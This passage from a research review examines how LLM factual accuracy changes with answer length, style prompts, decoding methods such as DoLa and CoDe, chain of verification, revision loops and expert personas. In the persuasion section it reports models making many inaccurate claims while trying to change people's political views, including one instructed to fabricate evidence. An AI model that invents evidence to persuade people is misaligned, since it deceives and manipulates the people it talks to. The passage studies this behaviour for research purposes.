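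These losses are small given how much longer the texts are. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims GPT-4o added between 100 and 500 words were true. A 500-word biography would then contain almost five times as many true claims as a 100-word one, and almost nine times as many false ones.

Jafari and colleagues found a similar pattern across models. On one set of prompts, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite made about 15 more claims per answer than the model that made the fewest, and had higher recall and lower precision. But they concluded that longer answers are "neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality", because some models balance recall and precision better by making fewer, more reliable claims.

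### Running out of facts or building on errors

Precision could fall with length because the model runs out of facts it can reliably produce, because early errors lead to later ones, or because the long text itself interferes with generation. Zhao and colleagues tested all three explanations on the biographies.

To test for distraction, they asked for a section of 100 to 500 words on the person's early life, followed by 200 words on the person's career. The length of the first section made almost no difference to the precision of the career section, which went from 92.5% to 92.3%.

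To test whether errors spread, researchers put false details into the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o write the rest. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The precision of the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the precision of the rest of the biography was 91.2%, slightly higher than the 90.8% after the original sentence.

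Finally, Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. The divided biographies were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate. For early life and career, for example, GPT-4o's precision was 88.3% when it covered both and 86.0% when it wrote 400 words about one at a time. They concluded that running out of reliable facts is the main cause of the lower accuracy.

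This is the best-controlled evidence that the number of claims matters, but it was a weak test of whether one error leads to others, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. By contrast, a model that has wrongly placed the king on the quay in Stockholm may well go on to describe his face as the ship sinks.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how errors cluster. They found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in consecutive claims and almost none between errors in claims further apart, and they called the effect weak. But when one claim in ten is false, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim is false about 19% of the time after a false claim and 9% after a true one.

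Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports a similar amount of clustering but interprets it in nearly the opposite way, concluding that errors snowball. In the Qwen3 family, a false claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be false in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Clustering alone doesn't show that one error causes another, because neighbouring claims tend to share a subject. A model may be accurate about a politician's career but not her childhood, so its errors will cluster in the passage about her childhood. Chakrabarti therefore intervened while the model was writing. A stronger model scored the candidates for the next token, and where the two models disagreed sharply, Chakrabarti lowered the probability of the tokens with unusual disagreement. Doing this only between a false claim and the start of the next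 claim prevented 21% to 60% of the errors that would have followed. What a model writes just after an error evidently affects its later accuracy, but some of the improvement may reflect information from the stronger model.

Sadi and colleagues tried a simpler intervention on 111 answers in which a wrong fact came before further claims. They replaced the fact with the right one and had the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, replacing the fact with a different wrong one worked about as well, so the improvement didn't depend on the new fact being true. When they asked for the facts separately, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. The first error in these answers therefore came from missing knowledge, which fits the claim-count view.

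The view is harder to reconcile with a result from *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025). Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered 3,000 factual questions in two ways, one at a time and in groups of five on the same topic. Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered one question at a time. The questions covered the same facts both times, so more obscure facts can't explain why the longer answers were less accurate.

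In the grouped answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth. Part of that drop may be due to the order of the questions, since another language model wrote them and may have put the easier ones first. Accuracy also rose to 57% after four correct answers in a row and fell to 24% after three wrong ones. But a run of correct answers may mean only that the topic was famous, since half the topics were among the most viewed pages on Wikipedia and half were among the least viewed.

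One of Zhao and colleagues' own examples seems to fit this explanation better than the idea that the model runs out of facts. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gives February 2010 as the start of his term as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh. The 200-word version wrongly dates his appointment to 2009. The shorter version had already given the date, so the error didn't come from needing a more obscure fact.

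Errors can also concentrate late in a text even when the model doesn't have to recall facts from memory. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) describes this in summaries of long documents, where all the facts are in the prompt. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports it in three models that describe images, and suggests that the accumulating context causes it, rather than length itself.

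The pattern isn't universal. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of answers. But its plots by position only cover answers of up to 12 claims, while GPT-4o's biographies averaged about 60, so a gradual decline in accuracy would be easy to miss. Running out of well-known facts is probably the main reason GPT-4o's longer biographies are less accurate, but other long texts contain errors for other reasons too.

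### When a shorter answer is less accurate

For some questions, asking a model for a brief answer makes it less accurate, which is the opposite of what we would expect if every extra claim were a risk. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, took questions from satirical news and put them to 17 models as if they were serious. One question was which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. A sample answer named Italy and described a nonexistent confidential agreement between Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni.

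In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used 876 of these tests in English, French and Spanish. About half included a request to be brief, such as "in a few words", and the rest had a neutral instruction or none. Asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%, and had no significant effect on the other six, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 Max.

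Dora (2025) suggests in Giskard's report *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that correcting a false premise requires a longer answer. A model that has to be brief must either give a short false answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful.

Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judges accepted any reply in which the model said it wasn't aware of the event, and that takes fewer than ten words. A model asked what the king said as the Vasa sank could answer "Nothing, he was in Prussia". Asking for an answer in a few words also implies that there is one, which may mislead the model. The experiment didn't separate these explanations.

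The Phare result shows that shorter answers are not always more accurate. This is less of a problem for the claim-count view, in which accuracy depends on which claims a text makes as well as how many. In the six-claim example, the model starts with what it knows best, so stopping early leaves out the claims it is most likely to get wrong. When the question contains a false premise, the shortest answer that fits is the name of a country, which is false, and keeping the answer short leaves out the correction.

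Brevity helps on other tasks. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems and found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of them, apparently because they elaborated too much. Asking the large models to be brief raised their accuracy by 26 points. Hakim selected these problems because the large models had done badly on them, so some improvement was likely on any second attempt. Still, the contrast with Phare is a good reason not to expect brevity to have the same effect on every task.

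Giskard's first round covered models from 2024 and early 2025. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports a second round, in which newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were little or no better at resisting hallucination than their predecessors. The post gives no new figures on the effect of brevity, so it is unclear whether asking for a short answer still harms accuracy as much.

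### Vivid details at equal length

The claim-count view predicts that two texts with the same number of claims, all equally well known, will be equally accurate, even if one is vivid and the other dull. It explains why a model makes more errors when a user asks for more detail. It may also explain some of the errors in persuasive conversations, if a model that argues with facts makes more claims. But it can't explain the steering experiment by Glazer and colleagues, where accuracy changed on questions that called for a single word or phrase.

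This explanation also doesn't account well for details that a model makes up for effect. In the Vasa story, the two false claims, the king on the quay and the band, arguably add the most to the scene. A model that can correctly state that Gustav Adolf was in Prussia could still put him on the quay, because a king seems to belong at the launch of a royal warship. Such an error wouldn't come from running out of facts. A plain account of the same length could have described the ship's high centre of gravity instead, and been more accurate with just as many claims.

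One way to isolate such inventions is to give the model all the facts it needs. In the strictest task in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), a model receives a list of claims and has to write a text that includes all of them and no others. The score counts the supported and unsupported claims in the text. A researcher could set this task twice with the same list, once asking for plain prose and once for vivid prose, and compare the number of additions. The researcher would still need to check whether the additions are true, because the score counts even true ones, such as the foreign agents in Stockholm, as unsupported.

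## The case that a good method can raise quality and keep accuracy

According to the first two explanations, accuracy falls because the reader gets something else, either invention or extra facts. According to the third, much of the loss brings the reader no benefit. On this view, most systems are well below their tradeoff curve, and a model that puts the Swedish king on the quay could have written an equally good scene without him. Whether better writing reduces accuracy then depends on how people prompt the model, how it picks its words and how it revises its drafts.

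A method supports this view if it improves the quality or the accuracy of a given model's text without lowering the other. Several methods come close, but few experiments measured both quality and accuracy on the same texts.

### Checking a draft

One way to make a text more accurate is to have the model check it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues introduced such a procedure, chain of verification, in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). Applied to the Vasa story, it would go like this:

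1. The model drafts the story, with the king on the quay.
2. It writes questions that test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Gustav II Adolf on 10 August 1628?"
3. It answers each question without seeing the draft. If it answers "Prussia", the answer conflicts with the draft.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the answers.

Leaving the draft out of the prompt in step 3 helps because a model tends to repeat its own errors when they are in the prompt. Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question stated.

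The procedure can work only if the model can correctly answer questions about facts that its draft gets wrong. When the researchers asked Llama 65B for lists such as politicians born in Boston, about 17% of the names were right, but the model answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. So at least half of the names were wrong even though the model could answer the question that exposed the error. Lists are a favorable test, however, because a model can more easily give a particular person's birthplace than name people born in a given city. In a biography, the draft and the checking question usually call for the same fact.

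Llama 65B's biographies improved all the same. The last two columns are approximate, since they come from multiplying the average precision by the average number of claims:

| Version | Precision | Claims per biography | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions and answers in one prompt | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| A separate prompt for each answer | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
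| Separate prompts, then an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version removed about half of the false claims and only one true claim in twenty. That is much better than simply writing less. Cutting biographies written by another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences raised precision only from 41.3% to 42.7%.

On some tasks, checking caused no loss of content. On 418 questions with several correct answers each, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. On the lists of people, the version with the highest precision removed more than three quarters of the wrong names, but also about a third of the few right ones.

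Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a model's first draft can be much less accurate than the model is capable of, which supports half of the third explanation. They didn't rate the prose.

### Changing how the model picks words

A decoding rule can also make text more accurate without a second draft. Chuang, Xie and colleagues proposed one in *DoLa* (2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers". Each layer of a model can produce its own prediction of the next token, and facts tend to emerge late. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may find Seattle plausible at every layer, while Olympia becomes likely only in the higher ones. DoLa favours tokens whose probability has grown:

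score(x) = log q_final(x) − log q_early(x)

Here q_final is the last layer's probability for token x and q_early is an earlier layer's. At each step, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. In an invented example, the last layer gives Stockholm 50% and Prussia 40% as the king's whereabouts, and the earlier layer gave them 50% and 5%. Stockholm's probability hasn't changed and Prussia's has grown eightfold, so if these are the only two candidates, DoLa gives Prussia 89%.

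Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points in four LLaMA models. In the 33-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that were true, informative or not, fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Without DoLa, that model had answered "I have no comment" 38% of the time, which counts as true.

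They also had GPT-4 rate the grammar and cohesion of answers to 80 other questions, with instructions to ignore the facts. On a scale from 1 to 10, DoLa raised the scores of the three smaller models by between 0.5 and 1 point, while the largest scored 8.01 with DoLa and 8.04 without it. Together with the TruthfulQA results, these ratings suggest that DoLa can improve accuracy without lowering quality, but the two sets of results come from different settings. DoLa compared the last layer with others in the upper part of the model for TruthfulQA, and with lower layers for the 80 open-ended questions. With the lower layers, the models gained less than four points on a test of choosing the factually correct continuation of a passage. Grammar and cohesion are also limited measures of narrative quality, since a dull text can have both.

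*Retrieval* can give a model facts it never learned, which neither of these methods does. It searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. In the biography test, PerplexityAI, which uses retrieval, was still more accurate about very obscure facts than Llama 65B with chain of verification.

Retrieved text can make the prose worse, because models tend to copy it. Yang, Si and colleagues, in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, studied this in conversations where the model gets a short passage to draw on. Their decoding rule, CoDe, runs the model twice for every token, once with the passage and once with only the conversation. The first run keeps the reply faithful and the second makes it sound natural. CoDe then mixes the raw scores:

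z = w · z_passage + (1 − w) · z_conversation

The weight w rises when the model is more confident with the passage than without it, and when the two runs disagree. The passage therefore has more influence, relative to the model's own habits, on tokens that depend on it than on tokens where both runs would continue in much the same way. CoDe then favours whichever of the best few candidates are most closely connected to the passage. In one of the paper's examples, this changes the number of seasons Michael Jordan played from the model's 14 to the 15 given in the passage.

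Here are the results for Llama2-7B-chat on one set of conversations. The first column is the share of replies that a model judge found faithful. Higher scores in the other two mean more varied wording and less copying:

| Decoding rule | Faithful | Variety of wording | Use without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 86.9% | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| Random choice among the likeliest tokens | 75.3% | 36.2 | 34.5 |
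| Context-aware decoding, which amplifies the passage's influence | 90.4% | 29.2 | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8% | 35.6 | 29.9 |

The first three rules trade faithfulness against variety. CoDe is the most faithful of the four and nearly as varied as random sampling, so this model could combine the two better than ordinary decoding allowed. Five people who compared replies in 200 conversations also preferred CoDe to the most-likely-token rule for faithfulness, naturalness and creativity, though the margin for creativity was only 1.25 to 1.

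CoDe seems to allow better combinations of non-copying and faithfulness, but a tradeoff between them remains. Removing the step that favours the passage raised the non-copying score from 29.9 to 33.9 but lowered the share of faithful replies from 90.8% to 85.5%.

Its advantage was also smaller in larger models, where there was less to fix. In the Qwen-2.5 family, switching from choosing the most likely token to random sampling lowered faithfulness by 5.1 points in the 3-billion-parameter model, 2.5 in the 7-billion model and 0.3 in the 14-billion model. All of these results concern faithfulness, so they apply to factual accuracy only if the passages are true.

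### Do the same methods make stories duller?

If accuracy and invention conflict, methods that reduce hallucination should make stories less inventive. Banerjee and colleagues expected this when they applied chain of verification, DoLa and retrieval to LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used two tests. In one, the models solved programming problems under growing restrictions, and the score was the share of techniques that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions. In the other, they revised a story to meet up to 39 constraints, and the score was the variety of word sequences. The table gives the change from each model's ordinary output:

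| Method | Stories | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | up 5–8% in LLaMA 1B and 8B, about 2% in Mistral 7B | up by as much as 12.5% in LLaMA 1B and 2–4% in two other models; mixed in Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | down about 8% in LLaMA 1B, 2–3% in LLaMA 8B and Mistral 7B | slightly down in most cases |
| Retrieval | not tested | between −5% and +3%, with no clear pattern |

So two methods with the same purpose had opposite effects, which is hard to explain if every gain in accuracy must reduce creativity. The measure closest to story quality, coherence multiplied by the share of constraints met, barely changed with either method.

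Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure factual accuracy, so their study doesn't show a model getting more accurate and more creative at once. For accuracy, they relied on the original papers, which used other models and tasks. They also ran the story test only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and ran only the programming test on the 70-billion-parameter model.

The gains in variety are modest too. The story score multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are unique, so it rises 8% if each share rises by only about 2.6%. Shorter stories also score higher because they have less room for repetition. If verification shortened the stories, as its effect on the biographies suggests it might, part of the gain could come from length.

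It is also unclear what there is to verify in a made-up story. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questions lead the model to explore alternatives, but they didn't isolate the cause, and any second draft might have had the same effect. Asking the model to revise the story without writing questions first would test this.

DoLa's token filter may explain some of the lost variety, without any conflict between facts and invention. To avoid nonsense, the original version of DoLa discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. If the verbs for the water at the gunports have probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5%, the cutoff is 6%, so the filter removes "shouldered", at 5%. This explanation assumes that Banerjee and colleagues kept the filter when they ran DoLa. The models' ordinary output was generated without one.

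Their own explanation is that DoLa subtracts the layers that support creativity. They trained simple classifiers to predict creative output from each layer's internal state, and the early layers predicted it best. Strengthening the five most predictive layers and weakening the five least predictive ones made the output more varied without making it less correct or coherent. This could equally support the first explanation. If subtracting early layers makes a model more accurate, strengthening them might make it less accurate, but nobody checked whether it does.

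Changing the prompt can also increase variety. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) asks a model to write several responses and state a probability for each, instead of giving a single answer. The paper attributes the lack of variety to post-training, where raters prefer familiar text, so a model learns to give the most typical response when it can give only one. In creative writing, the method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, and more capable models benefited more.

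*Verbalized Sampling* also reports no loss of factual accuracy, which is encouraging because the method increases diversity without raising the temperature. But the diversity and accuracy results presumably come from different tasks, since poems, stories and jokes contain few facts to get wrong. A test on varied accounts of one real event would be more informative.

Part of the gain may come from asking for several answers at once. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that one prompt asking for all the answers gave a more varied set than prompts asking for one or two at a time. On questions with a fixed set of right answers, such as naming a country in North America, the best model covered 96.9% of those answers on average, so a model can be both varied and accurate when many answers are true.

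### Revising in rounds

Repeated revision can bring a text very close to its source. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, had language models explain the predictions of other programs, such as whether a student would pass an exam. The source was a table of numbers showing how far each factor pushed the prediction up or down. One copy of the model, the narrator, wrote a short text about the four most important factors. Another extracted each factor's rank, direction and value from the text, and a simple program compared them with the table. The narrator then revised the text to fix any mismatches.

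With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts with at least one error fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp got all 100 right in one setting, when it started from the best available set of drafts, which it had written itself. This was the study's only perfect score, and it depends on a lenient rule. The check counts a value as correct if the text says "many absences" instead of giving a number, so a vague text can score as perfectly faithful.

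When He and Martens allowed up to nine revisions, most models stopped improving after two. Most of the remaining errors came from the checker, which misread ambiguous words such as "slightly" and "minor" when it tried to rank the factors.

He and Martens also added an editor, another copy of the model that suggested ways to make the text more coherent. The table gives the number of texts out of 100 that still had errors after two revisions:

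| Model | Feedback on faithfulness only | With the coherence editor as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 5 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 28 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 8 | 47 |

This is a fairly direct test of whether editing the prose harms faithfulness, and it did in all five models. Some of the editor's suggestions were harmless, such as replacing a misplaced "however". But it also suggested grouping similar factors, which meant they were no longer in order of importance, and sometimes reversing a factor's effect to fit common sense. For example, if the data show that students without family support are more likely to pass, the editor might suggest saying they are less likely to.

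The size of the effect is less certain. Revision without the editor stopped as soon as a text was faithful, but revision with the editor always went through all the rounds, which could add errors to texts that were already correct. He and Martens also didn't score coherence, because the automatic measure they tried was uninformative, so it is unclear how much the prose improved.

The result also depends on the editing setup. The editor's instructions included the text but apparently not the table, so it could not check whether a change introduced an error. Giving the editor the table, or checking faithfulness after the last edit, might prevent much of the loss of accuracy. Nobody has tried either on these texts, but both are easy to test.

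### What checking costs

The main reply to the third explanation is that these methods have drawbacks, one of which is extra computation. The most accurate version of chain of verification needs one prompt for the draft, one for the list of questions, two for each question and one for the final text. At one question per claim, the 14 claims in the Vasa story would take 31 prompts instead of one, although many can run at the same time. DoLa adds far less computation and slows generation by only 1 to 8%. CoDe needs two predictions for every token.

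Checking can also remove the details that make a text worth reading. A model is more likely to be unsure of the four sails or the depth of 32 metres than of the date, and if it answers a checking question wrongly, it can remove a true detail. The biographies lost few true claims, but Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't report whether those were the interesting ones. A story checked this way could gain precision but end up much like the plain version.

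The most serious limit is that chain of verification may confirm wrong answers if it has no outside data to check against, a problem noted in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A model that has wrongly learned that the king was in Stockholm will put him on the quay in the draft and repeat the error when it answers the verification question. When Sadi and colleagues asked their models separately about facts the models had got wrong, nearly all the answers were still wrong, so verification from memory would have helped little. DoLa also can't correct a falsehood that the model learned in training.

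Retrieval avoids this problem, but the text is only as accurate as the sources the search finds. If the search returned the Military History Now article on the Vasa, even a flawless check against it would change the story's 30 deaths to 50.

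## Do prompts that improve the writing make it less accurate?

The three explanations predict different results when a prompt asks for better writing. Suppose a user asks a model for a plain account of the sinking of the Vasa and then for a gripping one. If the tradeoff is built into the model, the gripping account should contain more errors even if it covers the same facts. If errors come from making more claims, the gripping account should be less accurate only when it adds facts, particularly obscure ones. If the loss of accuracy depends on the method, some ways of asking should improve the writing without making it less accurate.

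The obvious experiment is to vary only the requested style, then rate the writing and check the claims in the same texts. A limited search found no study that does this with a storytelling prompt. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) has suitable prompts, in 450 pairs such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher", but its model judges score only how story-like the texts are. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) measures accuracy. It hides one event in each of 156 storylines and scores whether a model fills the gap correctly, with some prompts including instructions that encourage invention. Few models got more than half right, and the scores depended heavily on the prompt, but the test doesn't assess how well the answers are written.

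Other experiments use prompts that ask for something close to good writing, such as persuasion or an expert's voice.

### Persuading people with facts

By far the largest of these studies is about politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. In most conversations, the model tried to persuade the participant of one position over two to ten turns. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

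The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The table shows how much each one changed the persuasive effect compared with the basic prompt, averaged over the experiments, and how many checkable claims the models made per conversation in the last experiment:

| Prompt | What the model should do | Persuasion, in points | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts, evidence and studies | +2.3 | 21.8 |
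| Mixture | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Basic | "Be as persuasive as you can" | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the user's own values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen before arguing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

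The information prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points under the basic prompt. Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more people, though the norms prompt nearly tripled the number of claims without persuading more people.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and they counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, which 81% did. On a sample of 198 messages, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers, although all of those messages came from one model.

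The information prompt made all four models in the last experiment less accurate:

| Model | Claims, other prompts | Claims, information prompt | Accurate, other prompts | Accurate, information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 2.9 | 10.9 | 89.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 9.4 | 27.8 | 78.3% | 62.1% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 73.2% | 44.9% |

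This fits the claim-count view well. If we sort the eight combinations of model and prompt by the number of claims, accuracy falls at every step but one. However, the extra claims were much less accurate than running out of well-known facts would lead us to expect. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for longer biographies, about nine in ten of the added claims were true. Here, a rough calculation gives 83% for the August version of GPT-4o, 66% for GPT-4.5, 54% for the March version and 28% for Grok-3. (It assumes that each model keeps the claims it would have made anyway, and it treats an average over conversations as an average over claims.)

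The wording of the prompt may explain part of the difference. It told the models to "focus on NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of" and to cite specific studies, which favoured obscure facts. The models also had to argue for an assigned position, so they had no use for well-known facts that weakened their case. The prompt therefore changed both which claims the models made and how many, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

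### Are the false claims persuasive?

If false claims can be more persuasive than true ones, accuracy and persuasion would conflict even when the number of claims is fixed. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, its share of accurate claims fell by 2.5 points. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

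Across all the conditions in their experiments, those with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were significantly less persuasive. The researchers conclude that the false claims are more likely a by-product of persuasion than its cause.

That supports the view that a better method could avoid the loss of accuracy. If people respond to the amount of evidence rather than to the false part of it, a model that checked its claims before making them could in principle stay persuasive. It might have fewer claims left to make, but the March version of GPT-4o made about 17 accurate claims per conversation under the information prompt and 7 under the others. Even without the false claims, it would have given more than twice as much evidence under the information prompt.

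### Did storytelling cost accuracy?

The accuracy comparison groups the storytelling prompt with six others against the information prompt, so it doesn't show how storytelling affected accuracy. The claim counts suggest that any loss of accuracy from extra claims was small. In the first two experiments, the models made nearly as few claims when telling stories as under the basic prompt (3.5 against 3.4 in the second). In the last experiment, they made 6.9 claims when telling stories and 4.3 under the basic prompt, but both were far below the 21.8 under the information prompt.

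A more basic problem is that the storytelling prompt tells the model to begin with a story about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE not in person". A model that has no such conversation to draw on must invent both the person and the story. A fact-checker with a search engine can't refute an anecdote about an unnamed stranger, so it might ignore the anecdote or mark it false for lack of evidence. A separate accuracy score for storytelling would therefore be hard to interpret, and we could learn little from it about prompts that ask for a true story told well.

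Storytelling also had an average effect of almost exactly zero on persuasion, the quality that the experiment measured. There was a small gain in one set of conversations and a small loss in another, neither statistically significant. Persuasiveness is only one kind of quality, and a story can be absorbing without changing anyone's views. Participants also rated how enjoyable the conversation was, which is closer to engagement. The replication materials are public, so someone could probably compare enjoyment and accuracy under each prompt without running a new experiment.

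Under the information prompt, participants' average rating of how much they had learned from the March version of GPT-4o rose from 71 to 80 out of 100, while the model's share of accurate claims fell by 16 percentage points. For Grok-3, the rating rose from 66 to 75, even though more than half of its claims were now inaccurate. Participants seem to have noticed that they were getting more information but not that more of it was wrong, so how informative readers find a text is a poor guide to its accuracy.

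### Training for persuasion

Prompts weren't the only thing that Hackenburg and colleagues varied. In one kind of post-training, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. In another, they fine-tuned Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They also compared two versions of GPT-4o that are probably the same size but had different post-training from OpenAI. All changes except the number of claims are in percentage points:

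| Change | Persuasion | Claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking replies, Llama models | +2.3 | +1.2 | −2.2 |
| Picking replies, commercial models in the last experiment | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.3 | +0.4 | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | +17 under the information prompt, +6.5 under the others | −12.5 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that methods which increased persuasion "also systematically decreased factual accuracy" is a little too strong. In the commercial models, picking replies made the conversations slightly more persuasive, and the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. Fine-tuning increased both the number of claims and their accuracy, though without a clear gain in persuasion, so a model can make more claims without becoming less accurate.

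The number of claims a model makes doesn't fully explain its accuracy, as two versions of GPT-4o show. Under the information prompt, the older August version made 10.9 claims per conversation, and 84.4% were accurate. Under the other prompts, the newer March version made 9.4, and only 78.3% were accurate, even though those prompts put less pressure on it to find obscure evidence. Something else in its post-training must have lowered its accuracy, but it is hard to say what because OpenAI hasn't published the details.

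Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, as long as they had the same post-training. Among the open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase in computation raised persuasion by 1.8 points and the share of accurate claims by 5 points. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, was accurate 40% of the time, and the largest, with 405 billion, was accurate 74% of the time. The information prompt, by contrast, made each model in the last experiment more persuasive but less accurate.

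Among the commercial models, which differ in post-training, size did not reliably predict persuasion or accuracy. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 got 70% of its claims right, compared with 83% for the much older GPT-3.5. In the last experiment, however, GPT-4.5 got 81% right, and the August version of GPT-4o also did 9 points better than in the second. Because results varied this much between experiments, it is risky to rely on a single figure. All of the models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the accuracy losses in current models could be larger or smaller.

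### Writing as an expert

Many users begin a prompt with a *persona*, an instruction such as "You are an expert maritime historian". In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested twelve personas in three lengths, mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured quality with MT-Bench, where a model judge scores answers to open-ended tasks in eight categories from 1 to 10. They measured knowledge with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

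In the main comparison, long personas improved the MT-Bench scores for writing, role-play, reasoning, science and information extraction. The gains were largest for extraction (0.65 points) and science (0.60). Scores fell for the humanities, mathematics and coding. On the exam questions, accuracy dropped from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest, so most of the loss occurred even with the shortest persona.

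In one of their examples, the task was to write an email requesting feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, the model wrote a short, adequate message, which the judge scored 7. With a writing persona, it added a subject line, a politer opening and a numbered list of questions, and the judge scored the email 9. The second email is better written in useful ways, but it contains hardly any facts that could be wrong.

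The claim that personas improve writing also looks weaker in the paper's full results. This table gives the score for the writing category and the share of exam questions answered correctly, without a persona and with the one that matched the task:

| Model | Writing, no persona | Writing, persona | Exam, no persona | Exam, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.20 | 7.30 | 71.7% | 69.0% |
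| Mistral-7B | 8.05 | 7.45 | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.35 | 7.20 | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 7.95 | 7.70 | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 7.60 | 6.25 | 52.6% | 34.4% |

The persona raised the writing score in only one of the five models, and by much less than the margin of error. In the other four, it lowered both the writing and accuracy scores, so these results don't show a tradeoff between the two.

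Extra claims can't explain why accuracy fell on the exam, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single option. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. That interference resembles the built-in tradeoff that Glazer and colleagues found when they pushed models toward creative writing during a trivia quiz.

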